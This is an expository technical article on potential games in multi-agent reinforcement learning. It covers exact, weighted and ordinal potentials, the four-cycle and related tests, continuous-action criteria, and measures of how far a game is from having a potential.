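# Testing whether several AI agents' incentives reduce to one shared objective

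## What it means for agents' incentives to share one objective

In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, accounts for every participant's incentive to change its own behaviour. The participants can have different payoffs and want different outcomes, but whenever one of them alone switches to another action, its gain or loss equals the change in the potential. The idea grew out of work on traffic and market competition. It matters in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When programs train together, their behaviour often fails to stabilise, and a potential is one of the few known reasons to expect it to stabilise.

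### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of agents (economists usually call them players), a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent, which is a number that depends on what everyone does. Higher payoffs are better. A unilateral deviation is a change of action by one agent while all the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can raise its own payoff by a unilateral deviation.

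An equilibrium is pure if every agent takes one definite action, and mixed if some agents randomise. Not every game has a pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to it if they differ. Whoever is losing can gain by turning its coin over, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

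Learning agents usually act many times, and then the thing an agent chooses is a policy, a rule for picking actions from what it observes. A run of the policies produces a stream of rewards for each agent, and the discounted sum of that stream is the agent's return. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, write the expected return of agent $i$ under the joint policies $\pi$ as

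$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With "policy" in place of "action" and expected return in place of payoff, the definitions of deviation and equilibrium carry over unchanged, although long-run payoffs bring complications of their own once actions affect future states. The examples below are all one-shot games.

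### One function for every agent's incentives

Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, and $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff. For any function $f$ of everyone's actions, let $\Delta_i f = f(a_i', a_{-i}) - f(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the change in $f$ when agent $i$ alone switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. A function $\phi$ of everyone's actions is an exact potential if, for every agent, every pair of its actions and every choice by the others,

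$$\Delta_i u_i = \Delta_i \phi.$$

Each agent has its own payoff function, but all the agents share a single $\phi$. A game that has such a $\phi$ is a potential game, and $\phi$ is unique up to an added constant.

Two looser versions are common. A weighted potential changes by the deviating agent's gain multiplied by a positive factor $w_i$, fixed for each agent. Suppose two agents try to pick the same side of the road, and matching raises the first agent's reward by 1 and the second's by 2. This game has no exact potential, because the same change from mismatch to match would have to raise $\phi$ by 1 when the first agent makes it and by 2 when the second does. It does have a weighted potential, which counts the second agent's gains at half. The distinction matters in machine learning, where the scale of a reward is often arbitrary, because multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive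 constant doesn't change its behaviour but can destroy an exact potential.

An ordinal potential has to match only the direction of the change in an agent's reward when that agent alone changes its strategy, so it rises exactly when the agent gains. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026) use this version in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*. They point out that a game with an ordinal potential has the same pure equilibria as the game in which every agent's reward is the potential itself.

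The best-known early case is Robert Rosenthal's, from 1973. Rosenthal studied agents who choose among shared resources, such as roads, where the delay on each road depends only on the number of drivers using it. For each road, add up the delay that one driver would face, the delay that two would face, and so on up to the number actually there, and then sum over the roads. A driver who changes roads removes the last term on the old road, which is the delay it used to suffer, and adds a term on the new road, which is the delay it suffers now. The total therefore moves by exactly that driver's own change in delay. (Delays are costs, so here the drivers push the function down; with the sign reversed it is a potential in the sense above.)

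Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named potential games and developed their general theory in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues note in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) that Rosenthal's congestion games and exact potential games are equivalent classes. Monderer and Shapley also found the four-cycle test, which checks for a potential by having two agents deviate in turn until play returns to its start.

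### A common function plus a dummy term

There is an equivalent way to write the definition, and it makes plainer what the agents do and do not share. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, sets the two side by side. A game has an exact potential if and only if every payoff has the form

$$u_i(a) = \phi(a) + d_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $\phi$ is the same for all agents and $d_i$, the dummy term, depends only on what the others do.

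Suppose the payoffs have the form $u_i = \phi + d_i$, where the dummy term $d_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s action $a_i$. If agent $i$ alone deviates, $d_i$ stays the same, so the agent's gain equals the change in $\phi$, which makes $\phi$ an exact potential. Conversely, suppose $\phi$ is an exact potential and define $d_i = u_i - \phi$. When agent $i$ alone changes its action, $u_i$ and $\phi$ change by the same amount, so $d_i$ does not depend on $a_i$ and is a dummy term. Leonardos and colleagues prove the same decomposition for policies and long-run values.

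An agent cannot affect its own dummy term, so it can ignore that term when choosing. But the term is still part of the agent's payoff, and the other agents' choices can make the term very large or very negative.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives −1. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. If both defect, each receives −2. Defecting therefore raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, from −1 to 0 if the other cooperates and from −3 to −2 if the other defects. The potential must also rise by 1 with each defection, so if we set it to 0 when both cooperate, it is 1 when one defects and 2 when both defect.

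| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs | Potential | Dummy terms | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | 0 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | 1 | −1, −4 | −3 |
| cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | 1 | −4, −1 | −3 |
| defect, defect | −2, −2 | 2 | −4, −4 | −4 |

In every row, each agent's payoff is the potential plus its own dummy term, which is −1 if the other agent cooperates and −4 if it defects. Almost all of the conflict in the game comes from the dummy terms, and neither agent can influence its own.

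The potential is highest at mutual defection, which is the worst outcome for the two agents together. In this game, the sum of payoffs equals −2 minus the potential in every row, so it falls as the potential rises. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, but the potential counts only the defector's gain.

### Shared incentives and shared welfare

Leonardos and colleagues describe the agents in a potential game as perfectly aligned with each other through the potential. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, so "aligned" has to be read narrowly.

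Agents have identical rewards if they all receive the same reward as each other in every outcome. Identical rewards imply that the agents have a common potential (the reward itself, with dummy terms of zero) and that they agree about which outcome is best. Neither a common potential nor agreement about the best outcome implies identical rewards. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has a common potential, yet each agent's favourite outcome is the one in which it alone defects.

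A game can lack a potential even when its agents agree on the best outcome. For example, matching pennies could have a third action, walking away, that pays each agent 10 if both take it and 0 if only one does. Both agents would then rank the same outcome first. But when both play heads or tails, the losing agent can still gain 2 by turning its coin, which makes the other agent the loser, and four such turns return play to where it began. A potential would have to rise at every turn and still end at its starting value, which is impossible even for an ordinal potential. If the agents ranked every outcome the same way, an ordinal potential would exist, since any one agent's payoff function would serve.

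The sum of all agents' rewards is generally not the shared objective, though it is a natural first guess. When one agent deviates alone, the sum changes by that agent's gain plus the changes in the other agents' rewards, so it is an exact potential only if those other changes always add up to zero. They don't even when all $n$ agents have identical rewards. In that case the sum changes by $n$ times the deviating agent's gain, which makes it a weighted potential.

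Market competition gives a less stylised case. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether a few firms, each pursuing its own profit, behave as if some single agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective, and derived the conditions under which they do. Consider two firms that make quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at a cost of $c$ per unit and sell at the price $A - b(q_1 + q_2)$. An exact potential is

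$$\phi = (A-c)(q_1+q_2) - b(q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_1 q_2).$$

The firms' joint profit is the same expression as the potential, but with $2q_1q_2$ in place of $q_1q_2$. Joint profit is highest at a total output of $(A-c)/2b$, the potential at $2(A-c)/3b$, and the combined welfare of consumers and firms at $(A-c)/b$. The fictitious objective is therefore neither the industry's profit nor the public's welfare.

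Social welfare is sometimes the potential, often in systems whose designer also writes the payoffs. *Handover-Optimal User Association Policy for LEO Satellite-based 5G NTN* (2026) models users who choose which low-orbit satellite to connect to, with utilities that make social welfare the exact potential. Even then, a pure equilibrium is only a local maximum of welfare, and there may be a better assignment that no user can reach by switching alone. More often, the potential and welfare have to be compared. In *Asymmetric Network Games*, Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025) study agents whose payoffs depend on their neighbours in a network. They measure welfare by total utility and bound how far the outcome that maximises their approximate potential can fall short of the best total.

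A potential also doesn't show how agents' payoffs change when they deviate together. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma switch from defecting to cooperating simultaneously. The potential falls by 2, but each agent gains 1 because each dummy term rises by 3. The definition relies on each agent's dummy term cancelling out, which requires the other agents' actions to stay fixed. Agents that can make binding agreements, or that a single operator retrains as a group, may therefore change their actions in ways that lower the potential.

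### Why anyone tests for a potential

Every game with a potential and finitely many outcomes has a pure equilibrium. At an outcome with the highest potential, no agent can raise the potential by changing its action alone, so no agent can gain by doing so. More generally, Sandholm notes that the pure equilibria are exactly the local maxima of the potential, meaning the outcomes where no single agent's move can raise it.

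Much of the interest in potential games among people who train agents comes from the guarantees these games allow for learning. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) observe in *NePPO* that many multi-agent learning algorithms are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium tractably only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, fully cooperative games, and potential games. In other games, learning can cycle or become chaotic. When agents in a finite potential game take turns making moves that improve their own payoffs, each move raises the potential, so the moves must eventually run out.

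That argument depends on the agents taking turns, because two agents that want to match can miss each other forever if both switch at once. Leonardos and colleagues handle simultaneous learning by having each agent adjust its policy in small steps along the gradient of its own value. The dummy term does not depend on the agent's own policy, so this gradient equals the gradient of the potential with respect to that policy. The agents therefore follow the same path as a single program doing gradient ascent on the potential, though each uses only its own rewards. They come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium in on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps if they know their gradients exactly, and $1/\epsilon^6$ if they estimate them from sampled runs.

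Lakheshar and Rezagholi's simulations give some sense of how much this can matter in practice. They generated 1,000 random games for two agents with ten actions each, then replaced every agent's rewards with an ordinal potential built to approximate the original incentives. Simulated learning converged in 96.6% of the altered games and 8.6% of the originals. The comparison somewhat favors the altered games, because the researchers stopped each original game no later than the point at which its altered version converged, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

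An exact potential also simplifies analysis. Replacing every agent's reward with the potential leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, so questions about many agents become questions about one function, and methods built for cooperative agents can be used. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) uses potential games, in which rewards may differ between agents, as the base case for an algorithm that handles more general cooperative games.

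Treating a game with a common payoff as one decision problem can mislead when the shared objective has several peaks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this treatment is correct for a central planner but wrong for independent learners, since it preserves the best attainable value but not which of several optimal combinations the agents will pick. Independent learners can also stop at a lower peak that a planner would reject. Slade's result narrows the possibilities a little, because equilibria that are not maxima of the fictitious objective are unstable outside special cases. The prisoner's dilemma has only one peak, and both a planner maximising the potential and two separate learners end at mutual defection.

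## Exact tests when every payoff is known

When a table lists every agent's payoff for every combination of actions, arithmetic is enough to determine whether the game has a potential. Monderer and Shapley's four-cycle test is the natural place to start, because most of the faster methods are shortened versions of it.

### The four-cycle test

Choose two agents, $i$ and $j$, and two actions for each: $a$ and $a'$ for agent $i$, $b$ and $b'$ for agent $j$. All the other agents keep the same actions throughout, so the notation can leave them out. Agent $i$ switches from $a$ to $a'$, agent $j$ switches from $b$ to $b'$, agent $i$ switches back, and then agent $j$ does. Add up what each mover gains at its own step:

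$$S = [u_i(a',b) - u_i(a,b)] + [u_j(a',b') - u_j(a',b)] + [u_i(a,b') - u_i(a',b')] + [u_j(a,b) - u_j(a,b')].$$

The game has an exact potential if and only if $S = 0$ for every such cycle.

One direction is immediate. If a potential $\phi$ exists, each bracket equals the change in $\phi$ at that step, and the four changes sum to zero because play ends where it began.

For the other direction, suppose every cycle sums to zero. We can build a potential by giving any one starting outcome the value 0. The value of another outcome $x$ is the total of the movers' gains as the agents switch, one at a time, from their starting actions to their actions in $x$. The order of the switches doesn't affect this total. If $i$ and $j$ move consecutively, swapping their moves gives another route between the same two outcomes. The two routes form a four-cycle, which sums to zero, so they have the same total.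 Repeated swaps of neighbouring moves turn any order into any other.

If agent $k$ alone deviates from $x$ to $x'$, we can compute the values of both outcomes with agent $k$ moving last. All earlier moves are then the same, so the two values differ by exactly $u_k(x') - u_k(x)$. The constructed function is therefore a potential.

The table below applies the test to matching pennies and to two coordination games, in which the agents receive something only if their actions match. All three games start with the actions matched.

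| Step | Matching pennies | Coordination, a match pays 1 and 1 | Coordination, a match pays 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 switches | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Agent 1 switches | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Agent 2 switches back | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Agent 1 switches back | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | 8 | 0 | −2 |

Going around the cycle in the opposite direction reverses the sign of the sum, so only its size matters. Each game has only one cycle, so this sum is enough to determine whether the game has an exact potential. Only the coordination game with equal payoffs has one.

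Regrouping the terms of $S$ shows what the test compares. For each agent $k$ in the pair, define the cross-effect

$$D_k = u_k(a,b) - u_k(a',b) - u_k(a,b') + u_k(a',b').$$

The cross-effect $D_k$ is the amount by which the other agent's switch changes what agent $k$ gains from its own switch. The cycle sum is $S = D_j - D_i$, so a game has an exact potential exactly when any two agents affect each other's incentives equally. The cross-effects are 4 and −4 in matching pennies, and both are 2 in the coordination game with equal pay.

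*On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) points out that a game with many agents has an exact potential if and only if every two-agent game inside it does, since each cycle involves only two movers. This condition is demanding because each pair must pass for every combination of actions the remaining agents might take.

### How much checking it takes

With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of actions for each of the two movers, and $m^{n-2}$ combinations of actions for everyone else. The number of four-cycles is therefore

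$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\left(\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\right)^2 m^{n-2}.$$

Hino (2011) found that most of these cycles are redundant. With each agent's actions listed in any order, it is enough to check the cycles in which both agents switch between neighbours on their lists. A cycle in which one agent switches from its first action to its third is the sum of two smaller cycles, one from first to second and one from second to third, because the moves along their common side cancel. Checking only neighbours cuts the count by a factor of $m^2/4$, to $\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)(m-1)^2m^{n-2}$.

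Even this set has some redundancy once there are three agents. If three agents have two actions each, the eight outcomes are the corners of a cube and the six four-cycles are its faces. Going round every face clockwise, as seen from outside, covers each edge twice, in opposite directions. The six sums therefore add to zero, so if five are zero, the sixth must be too. Liu and Zhu's method gives exactly five equations for this case.

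In general, the smallest number of linear equations that can separate potential games from other games is the number of entries in a full payoff table minus the number of free numbers in a potential game. The table has $nm^n$ entries. A potential has $m^n$ entries and the dummy terms have $nm^{n-1}$ between them, less one because a constant can move from the potential to the dummy terms without changing any payoff. The minimum is therefore $(n-1)m^n - nm^{n-1} + 1$. Sandholm gives this count, and Liu and Zhu were the first to write down a set of equations that attains it. For games with ten actions per agent, the numbers are as follows.

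| Agents | Payoffs in the table | All four-cycles | Neighbouring actions only | Fewest equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2,025 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 60,750 | 2,430 | 1,701 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 20.25 million | 810,000 | 350,001 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 9.1 trillion | 365 billion | 80 billion |

Sandholm's own test compares whole payoff tables for one pair of agents at a time. With everyone else's actions fixed, each agent's payoffs form an $m \times m$ table. The test subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column from every entry, then adds back the overall mean. This removes everything that depends on one agent's action alone, including the dummy terms. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two agents' remaining tables are identical, for every pair and every choice of actions by the others. The test takes about as long as Hino's, but Sandholm judges Hino's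 preferable in practice because it needs less storage and preparation.

### Recovering the potential as well

Hino's and Sandholm's pairwise tests determine only whether a potential exists, while two other methods also construct it. The more direct one follows the proof above. It assigns values outward from a starting outcome, reaching each outcome once, and then checks that the remaining deviations agree with those values.

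The other method solves for the dummy terms. If a potential exists, then $\phi = u_i - d_i$ for every agent, and subtracting agent 1's version from agent $i$'s gives

$$u_i(a) - u_1(a) = d_i(a_{-i}) - d_1(a_{-1}), \qquad i = 2, \dots, n.$$

The only unknowns are the dummy terms on the right. Daizhan Cheng proposed this linear system in 2014 as the "potential equation" and proved that it has a solution exactly when the game has a potential. Any solution gives the potential as $u_1 - d_1$. The system has $(n-1)m^n$ equations in $nm^{n-1}$ unknowns, so a general-purpose solver would be slow. But each equation contains only two unknowns, so substitution is enough. The test sets one dummy term to zero, works out the others from it, and checks for a contradiction.

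For two agents, Liu and Zhu reduce the solution to a formula, which adds the last row of the difference $u_2 - u_1$ to every row of agent 1's payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, agent 1 defects in the last row, where the difference is −3 if agent 2 cooperates and 0 if it defects. The formula gives −4 for mutual cooperation, −3 when only one agent defects and −2 for mutual defection. Adding 4 to each value recovers the earlier potential of 0, 1 and 2.

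| Method | Running time grows as | Working storage beyond the payoffs | Returns the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four-cycles | $n^2m^{n+2}$ | a few numbers | no |
| Neighbouring four-cycles (Hino) | $n^2m^n$ | a few numbers | no |
| Centred tables (Sandholm) | $n^2m^n$ | $m^2$ | no |
| Building a candidate potential | $nm^n$ | $m^n$ | yes |
| Potential equation, by substitution | $nm^n$ | $nm^{n-1}$ | yes |

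All five running times are exponential in the number of agents, and no algorithm can avoid this for an arbitrary payoff table. Changing a single payoff in a potential game by any amount changes the sum of every four-cycle that uses it by the same amount, so the game no longer has an exact potential. A method that certifies a potential must therefore read all $nm^n$ payoffs.

### Units and unknown weights

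The coordination game with unequal pay is the road example from the previous section. It has a weighted potential but fails the exact test because its cross-effects, 2 and 4, are unequal, which gives a cycle sum of 2 in absolute value.

For a weighted potential, the test becomes $w_iD_i = w_jD_j$ on every cycle, with one positive weight per agent. In the coordination game, weights of 1 and ½ work. Matching pennies still fails because its cross-effects have opposite signs, so no positive weights can make them equal.

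If the weights are unknown, any cycle on which both cross-effects are non-zero determines the ratio of the two agents' weights, and every other cycle for that pair must be consistent with that ratio. With three or more agents, the ratios for different pairs must also be consistent with each other. For example, if agent 1's weight is twice agent 2's, and agent 2's is three times agent 3's, then any cycle on which agents 1 and 3 interact must be consistent with agent 1's weight being six times agent 3's.

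Cheng and Ji (2021), in *Weighted and Near Weighted Potential Games with Application to Game Theoretic Control*, find weights by repeated estimation instead. They start with equal weights, solve the potential equation for the dummy terms as nearly as possible, hold those terms fixed while they solve for better weights, and repeat. In their worked example, one agent has two actions and the other has three. The second agent's estimated weight is 1.0443 after one round and settles at 2 after 214 rounds. Their weights multiply the potential rather than the payoffs, so their 2 corresponds to ½ here. The ratio can be found without iteration from the cross-effects in the same game, which are 0 and 0 on one pair of neighbouring actions and 4 and 8 on the other.

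Repeated estimation is more useful when no weights fit exactly, since it still returns a nearby weighted potential game. It needs care as a strict test. The error falls at every round, and Cheng and Ji argue that the procedure must therefore find the right weights, but the error can still level off above zero. The signs of the weights also need checking, because on matching pennies the first round gives the second agent a weight of −1, which fits perfectly but reverses that agent's preferences.

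### The ordinal test

An ordinal potential matches only the sign of the deviating player's payoff change, so it must stay constant when that player is indifferent. A weak improvement cycle is a sequence of unilateral deviations that returns to its start, in which no deviating player loses and at least one gains. A game with such a cycle has no ordinal potential, because the potential would have to rise at least once and never fall, yet return to its starting value. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, proved the converse, that a game without weak improvement cycles has an ordinal potential, provided its outcomes meet a condition on how they can be ordered. Games with finitely or countably many outcomes always meet this condition.

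Lakheshar and Rezagholi turn the theorem into an algorithm. It draws an arrow for every deviation that does not hurt the mover, then groups the outcomes that can reach one another along the arrows. If any arrow within a group represents a strict gain, it belongs to a weak improvement cycle and the game has no ordinal potential. Otherwise, the groups can be ranked so that every arrow between them leads to a higher rank, and the rank is an ordinal potential. The running time is proportional to the total number of outcomes and arrows. There are up to $n(m-1)m^n$ arrows, more than Lakheshar and Rezagholi account for in their running-time estimate.

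Checking four-cycles alone is not enough to show that a game has an ordinal potential. Suppose three agents each have a switch, and all the switches start off. Agents 1, 2 and 3 turn theirs on in that order, then turn them off in the same order, and each agent gains at each of its moves. Suppose also that no agent wants to leave either of the two outcomes this sequence misses. The eight outcomes form a cube, and every face contains one of those two, so play cannot cycle around any face. Fixing any one agent's switch therefore leaves a two-agent game with an ordinal potential, but the six-step cycle rules out an ordinal potential for the whole game.

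An advantage of the ordinal test is that its result doesn't depend on the payoffs' units. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive number leaves every comparison unchanged, as does any other transformation that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms of positive payoffs. The same multiplication doesn't affect the weighted test's result, but taking logarithms can change it.

A game can also pass the ordinal test when the agents' cross-effects have opposite signs. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is changed so that agent 1 gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while agent 2 gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The cross-effects are now 1 and −1, so the game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential. But each agent always gains by defecting, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential.

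The ordinal test ignores the size of the gains. An agent facing opponents who randomise needs those sizes to weigh a large gain in one case against a small loss in another. An ordinal potential therefore identifies the pure equilibria but may give the wrong mixed ones. The convergence result for gradient learning in the previous section also depends on exact sizes, so it doesn't follow from an ordinal potential.

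Ties can make the ordinal test stricter than necessary for some purposes. In one of Lakheshar and Rezagholi's examples, two agents choose among three actions worth 3, 2 and 1. If they choose the same action, both receive its value. Otherwise, the agent with the more valuable action receives the smaller of the two values and the other receives nothing. The agents rank the matched outcomes the same way, and every sequence of improving moves ends. But the game has no ordinal potential, because it has a weak improvement cycle in which one move raises the mover's payoff and the other three leave it unchanged.

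This game does have a generalised ordinal potential, a function that must rise when the mover gains but may change in any way when the mover is indifferent. In a finite game, such a function guarantees that every sequence of strictly improving moves ends. But it is less informative about incentives, because any function would qualify if no agent's payoff ever varied.

### Actions on a continuous scale

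Prices, quantities and power levels vary continuously, so no table can list every payoff. The four-cycle theorem still holds, since its proof doesn't require a finite number of actions, but there are infinitely many cycles to check, so a proof has to use the payoff formulas. One common approach is to compare derivatives, which requires smooth payoffs. The tests on trained agents in a later section also rely on this comparison.

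Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, give a test that uses only differences, so payoffs may jump. For two agents at positions $z = (z_i, z_j)$, let $h_{ij}(z, y)$ be the movers' total gain when agent $i$ moves by $y_i$ and then agent $j$ moves by $y_j$. The game has an exact potential if and only if

$$h_{ij}(z, y) = h_{ij}(0, z+y) - h_{ij}(0, z)$$

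for every pair of agents, every $z$ and $y$, and every choice by the others. In words, the total gain on the way from $z$ to $z+y$ must equal the total from zero to $z+y$ minus the total from zero to $z$. The theorem assumes either that the payoff formulas make sense for all real numbers, or that each agent's set of actions is symmetric around zero and includes it.

The test is much simpler for aggregative games, in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum of everyone's actions. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2023), in *Characterization of Potential Games*, explain that the actions of agents outside the pair being tested then matter only through their total. In a market of 100 firms, the test for each pair can therefore use the sum of the other 98 firms' actions instead of 98 separate values.

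The quantity-setting firms from the previous section are an example. Let $s$ be the total output of all firms other than 1 and 2. If firm 1 goes from zero to $x_1$ and firm 2 then goes from zero to $x_2$, their gains add up to

$$h_{12}(0, x) = (A - c - bs)(x_1 + x_2) - b(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2).$$

When firm 1 moves from $z_1$ to $z_1 + y_1$, this expression changes by exactly firm 1's gain. The same is true for firm 2, so the equation holds. When $s = 0$, the expression is the two-firm potential given earlier. For more than two firms, Arefizadeh and colleagues construct the potential by having firms enter the market one at a time and adding up the profit each makes on entry. Rosenthal's potential for traffic has the same form, with drivers joining the roads one by one.

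Some aggregative games have no exact potential. If one firm measures its profit in cents and the others use dollars, the cross-effects no longer match, and the market has only a weighted potential. A similar requirement applies when firms set prices rather than quantities. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives linear and symmetric demand, where each firm's price affects its rival's sales equally, as the case in which price competition has an exact potential.

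### What a proof requires

When every payoff is known exactly, it is possible to prove either that an exact potential exists or that none does, but proving that none does can take far less evidence. A single four-cycle with a non-zero sum is enough, however large the game, and checking it uses only eight payoffs, two at each of four outcomes. Proving that a potential exists requires every payoff, or a formula that covers them all. If actions are continuous, testing particular values can therefore refute a potential but cannot prove that one exists.

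The payoffs also have to be exactly right. In a game with two agents and ten actions each, the possible payoff tables form a 200-dimensional space, while the exact potential games form a subspace of only 119 dimensions, so almost any small error turns a potential game into one that isn't. Even computer rounding can make a sum that should be zero slightly non-zero, so a strict proof needs whole numbers or fractions. Allowing a tolerance avoids false failures, but then a pass shows only that the game is close to having a potential, and how close has to be measured. Payoffs estimated from sampled runs have errors far larger than rounding errors.

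## Measuring how far a game is from having a common potential

A game that lacks an exact potential only because of a rounding error fails the exact test, just as matching pennies does. To distinguish such games, researchers use two measures of how well the best candidate potential reproduces the agents' gains. Potentialness summarises the fit across all unilateral deviations as a score from 0 to 1. The gap α is the largest mismatch on any single deviation, in units of payoff. A game can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

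### Splitting a game's incentives into parts

Potentialness is based on a decomposition that *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) introduced. The paper treats each outcome as a point and connects two points with an edge if one agent can move play between them by changing only its own action. The flow along an edge is the moving agent's gain, and its sign reverses when the edge is crossed in the opposite direction. A game has an exact potential if each point can be assigned a number so that the flow along every edge equals the increase in that number.

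The decomposition then takes four steps.

1. For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, average the agent's payoff over its own actions and subtract that average. The averages make up the non-strategic part of the game. They are dummy terms, so removing them changes no gain.
2. Write the gains on the edges.
3. Find the function $\phi$ whose differences come closest to the gains, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared mismatches. Those differences are the potential part of the flow.
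4. Subtract the potential part from the gains. What remains is the harmonic part.

Step 3 amounts to solving one linear equation per outcome. If $g(a', a)$ is the mover's gain on the way from $a'$ to $a$, then for every outcome $a$

$$\sum_{a'} \left[\phi(a) - \phi(a')\right] = \sum_{a'} g(a', a),$$

where both sums run over the outcomes one deviation away from $a$. It follows that the mismatches around any outcome cancel, so as much of the harmonic part flows into each point as flows out. It circulates and never accumulates anywhere. Matching pennies consists of nothing else.

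On a general network, a flow can also circulate around triangles. This can't happen in a game, because three outcomes that are all one deviation apart differ only in one agent's action. The gains around the triangle are then differences in that agent's payoff, so they sum to zero.

Candogan and colleagues prove that almost no purely harmonic game has a pure equilibrium, and that choosing every action with equal probability is always an equilibrium of such a game. The non-strategic part affects only welfare. They show that changing this part alone can turn any game into one whose pure equilibria are exactly its Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Both measures here ignore the non-strategic part, so neither indicates whether the agents end up well off.

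Bichler and colleagues turn the decomposition into a score. With $X_P$ for the potential part of the flow and $X_H$ for the harmonic part, potentialness is

$$P = \frac{\lVert X_P \rVert}{\lVert X_P \rVert + \lVert X_H \rVert},$$

where the norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all edges. An exact potential game scores 1 and a purely harmonic game scores 0.

### A game with two units of payoff

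The coordination game in which a match pays agent 1 one unit and agent 2 two units shows how the score works and what is wrong with it. In the previous section, its gains around the cycle were −2, 1, −2 and 1, which sum to −2. The harmonic part must be equal on all four edges, because the flow into each point must equal the flow out, so each edge gets a quarter of the sum, −0.5. Subtracting this leaves a potential part of −1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, which corresponds to a potential 1.5 higher at a match than at a mismatch. The norm of the potential part is $\sqrt{4 \times 1.5^2} = 3$ and that of the harmonic part is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1$, so potentialness is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$.

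The payoffs themselves split in the same way.

| | Payoff | Potential part | Harmonic part | Non-strategic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, match | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1, mismatch | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, match | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Agent 2, mismatch | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

The harmonic part is a small game of matching pennies, in which agent 2 wants to match and agent 1 wants to differ. But in the actual game both agents want to match, and halving agent 2's payoffs would raise the score to 1 without changing anyone's behaviour. For two agents with equally many actions, the potential part is essentially the average of their payoffs and the harmonic part is half the difference, so a difference in units shows up in the decomposition as a conflict of interest.

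If a match gives one agent a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of $k$, where $k \ge 1$, the score is $(k+1)/(2k)$. Recording one agent's payoffs in cents and the other's in dollars therefore lowers the score of a perfect coordination game from 1 to 0.505, although the game still has a weighted potential.

### The worst mismatch

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) measure distance differently in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*. They look for the potential game whose gains differ least from the original's on the worst unilateral deviation. In the notation used earlier, the gap is

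$$\alpha = \min_{\phi}\ \max\ \big| \Delta_i u_i - \Delta_i \phi \big|,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change when agent $i$ alone switches actions, and the maximum covers every agent, every pair of its actions and every choice by the others.

Linear programming computes this exactly for a finite game. The unknowns are α and the value of $\phi$ at each outcome. The program minimizes α subject to two inequalities per edge, which keep that edge's mismatch between −α and α. A game with two agents and ten actions each has 101 unknowns and 1,800 inequalities.

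The gap can also be computed from cycles. Changes in $\phi$ sum to zero around any cycle, so if the movers' gains around a cycle of $L$ steps sum to $S$, some step must have a mismatch of at least $|S|/L$. The smallest achievable gap equals the largest value of $|S|/L$ over all cycles. A game with two agents and two actions each has only one cycle, so its gap is $|S|/4$, or 0.5 for the coordination game above.

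Measuring the gap in larger games requires checking longer cycles. Candogan and colleagues give an example with three agents in a circle, where each agent loses 1 if it chooses the same action as the next agent and gains 1 if it chooses differently. The gap is 2, because the agents can go round a cycle of six moves, each of which raises the moving agent's payoff by 2. Checking only four-cycles would suggest a gap of 1, because each of them sums to 4 or −4.

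If an outcome $a^*$ maximizes the candidate potential $\phi$, it is an α-approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than α by deviating alone. This holds because a unilateral deviation from $a^*$ cannot raise $\phi$, and the deviator's gain exceeds the change in $\phi$ by at most the gap α. The bound is useful when α is small, but not in matching pennies, where α is 2 and no agent can ever gain more than 2.

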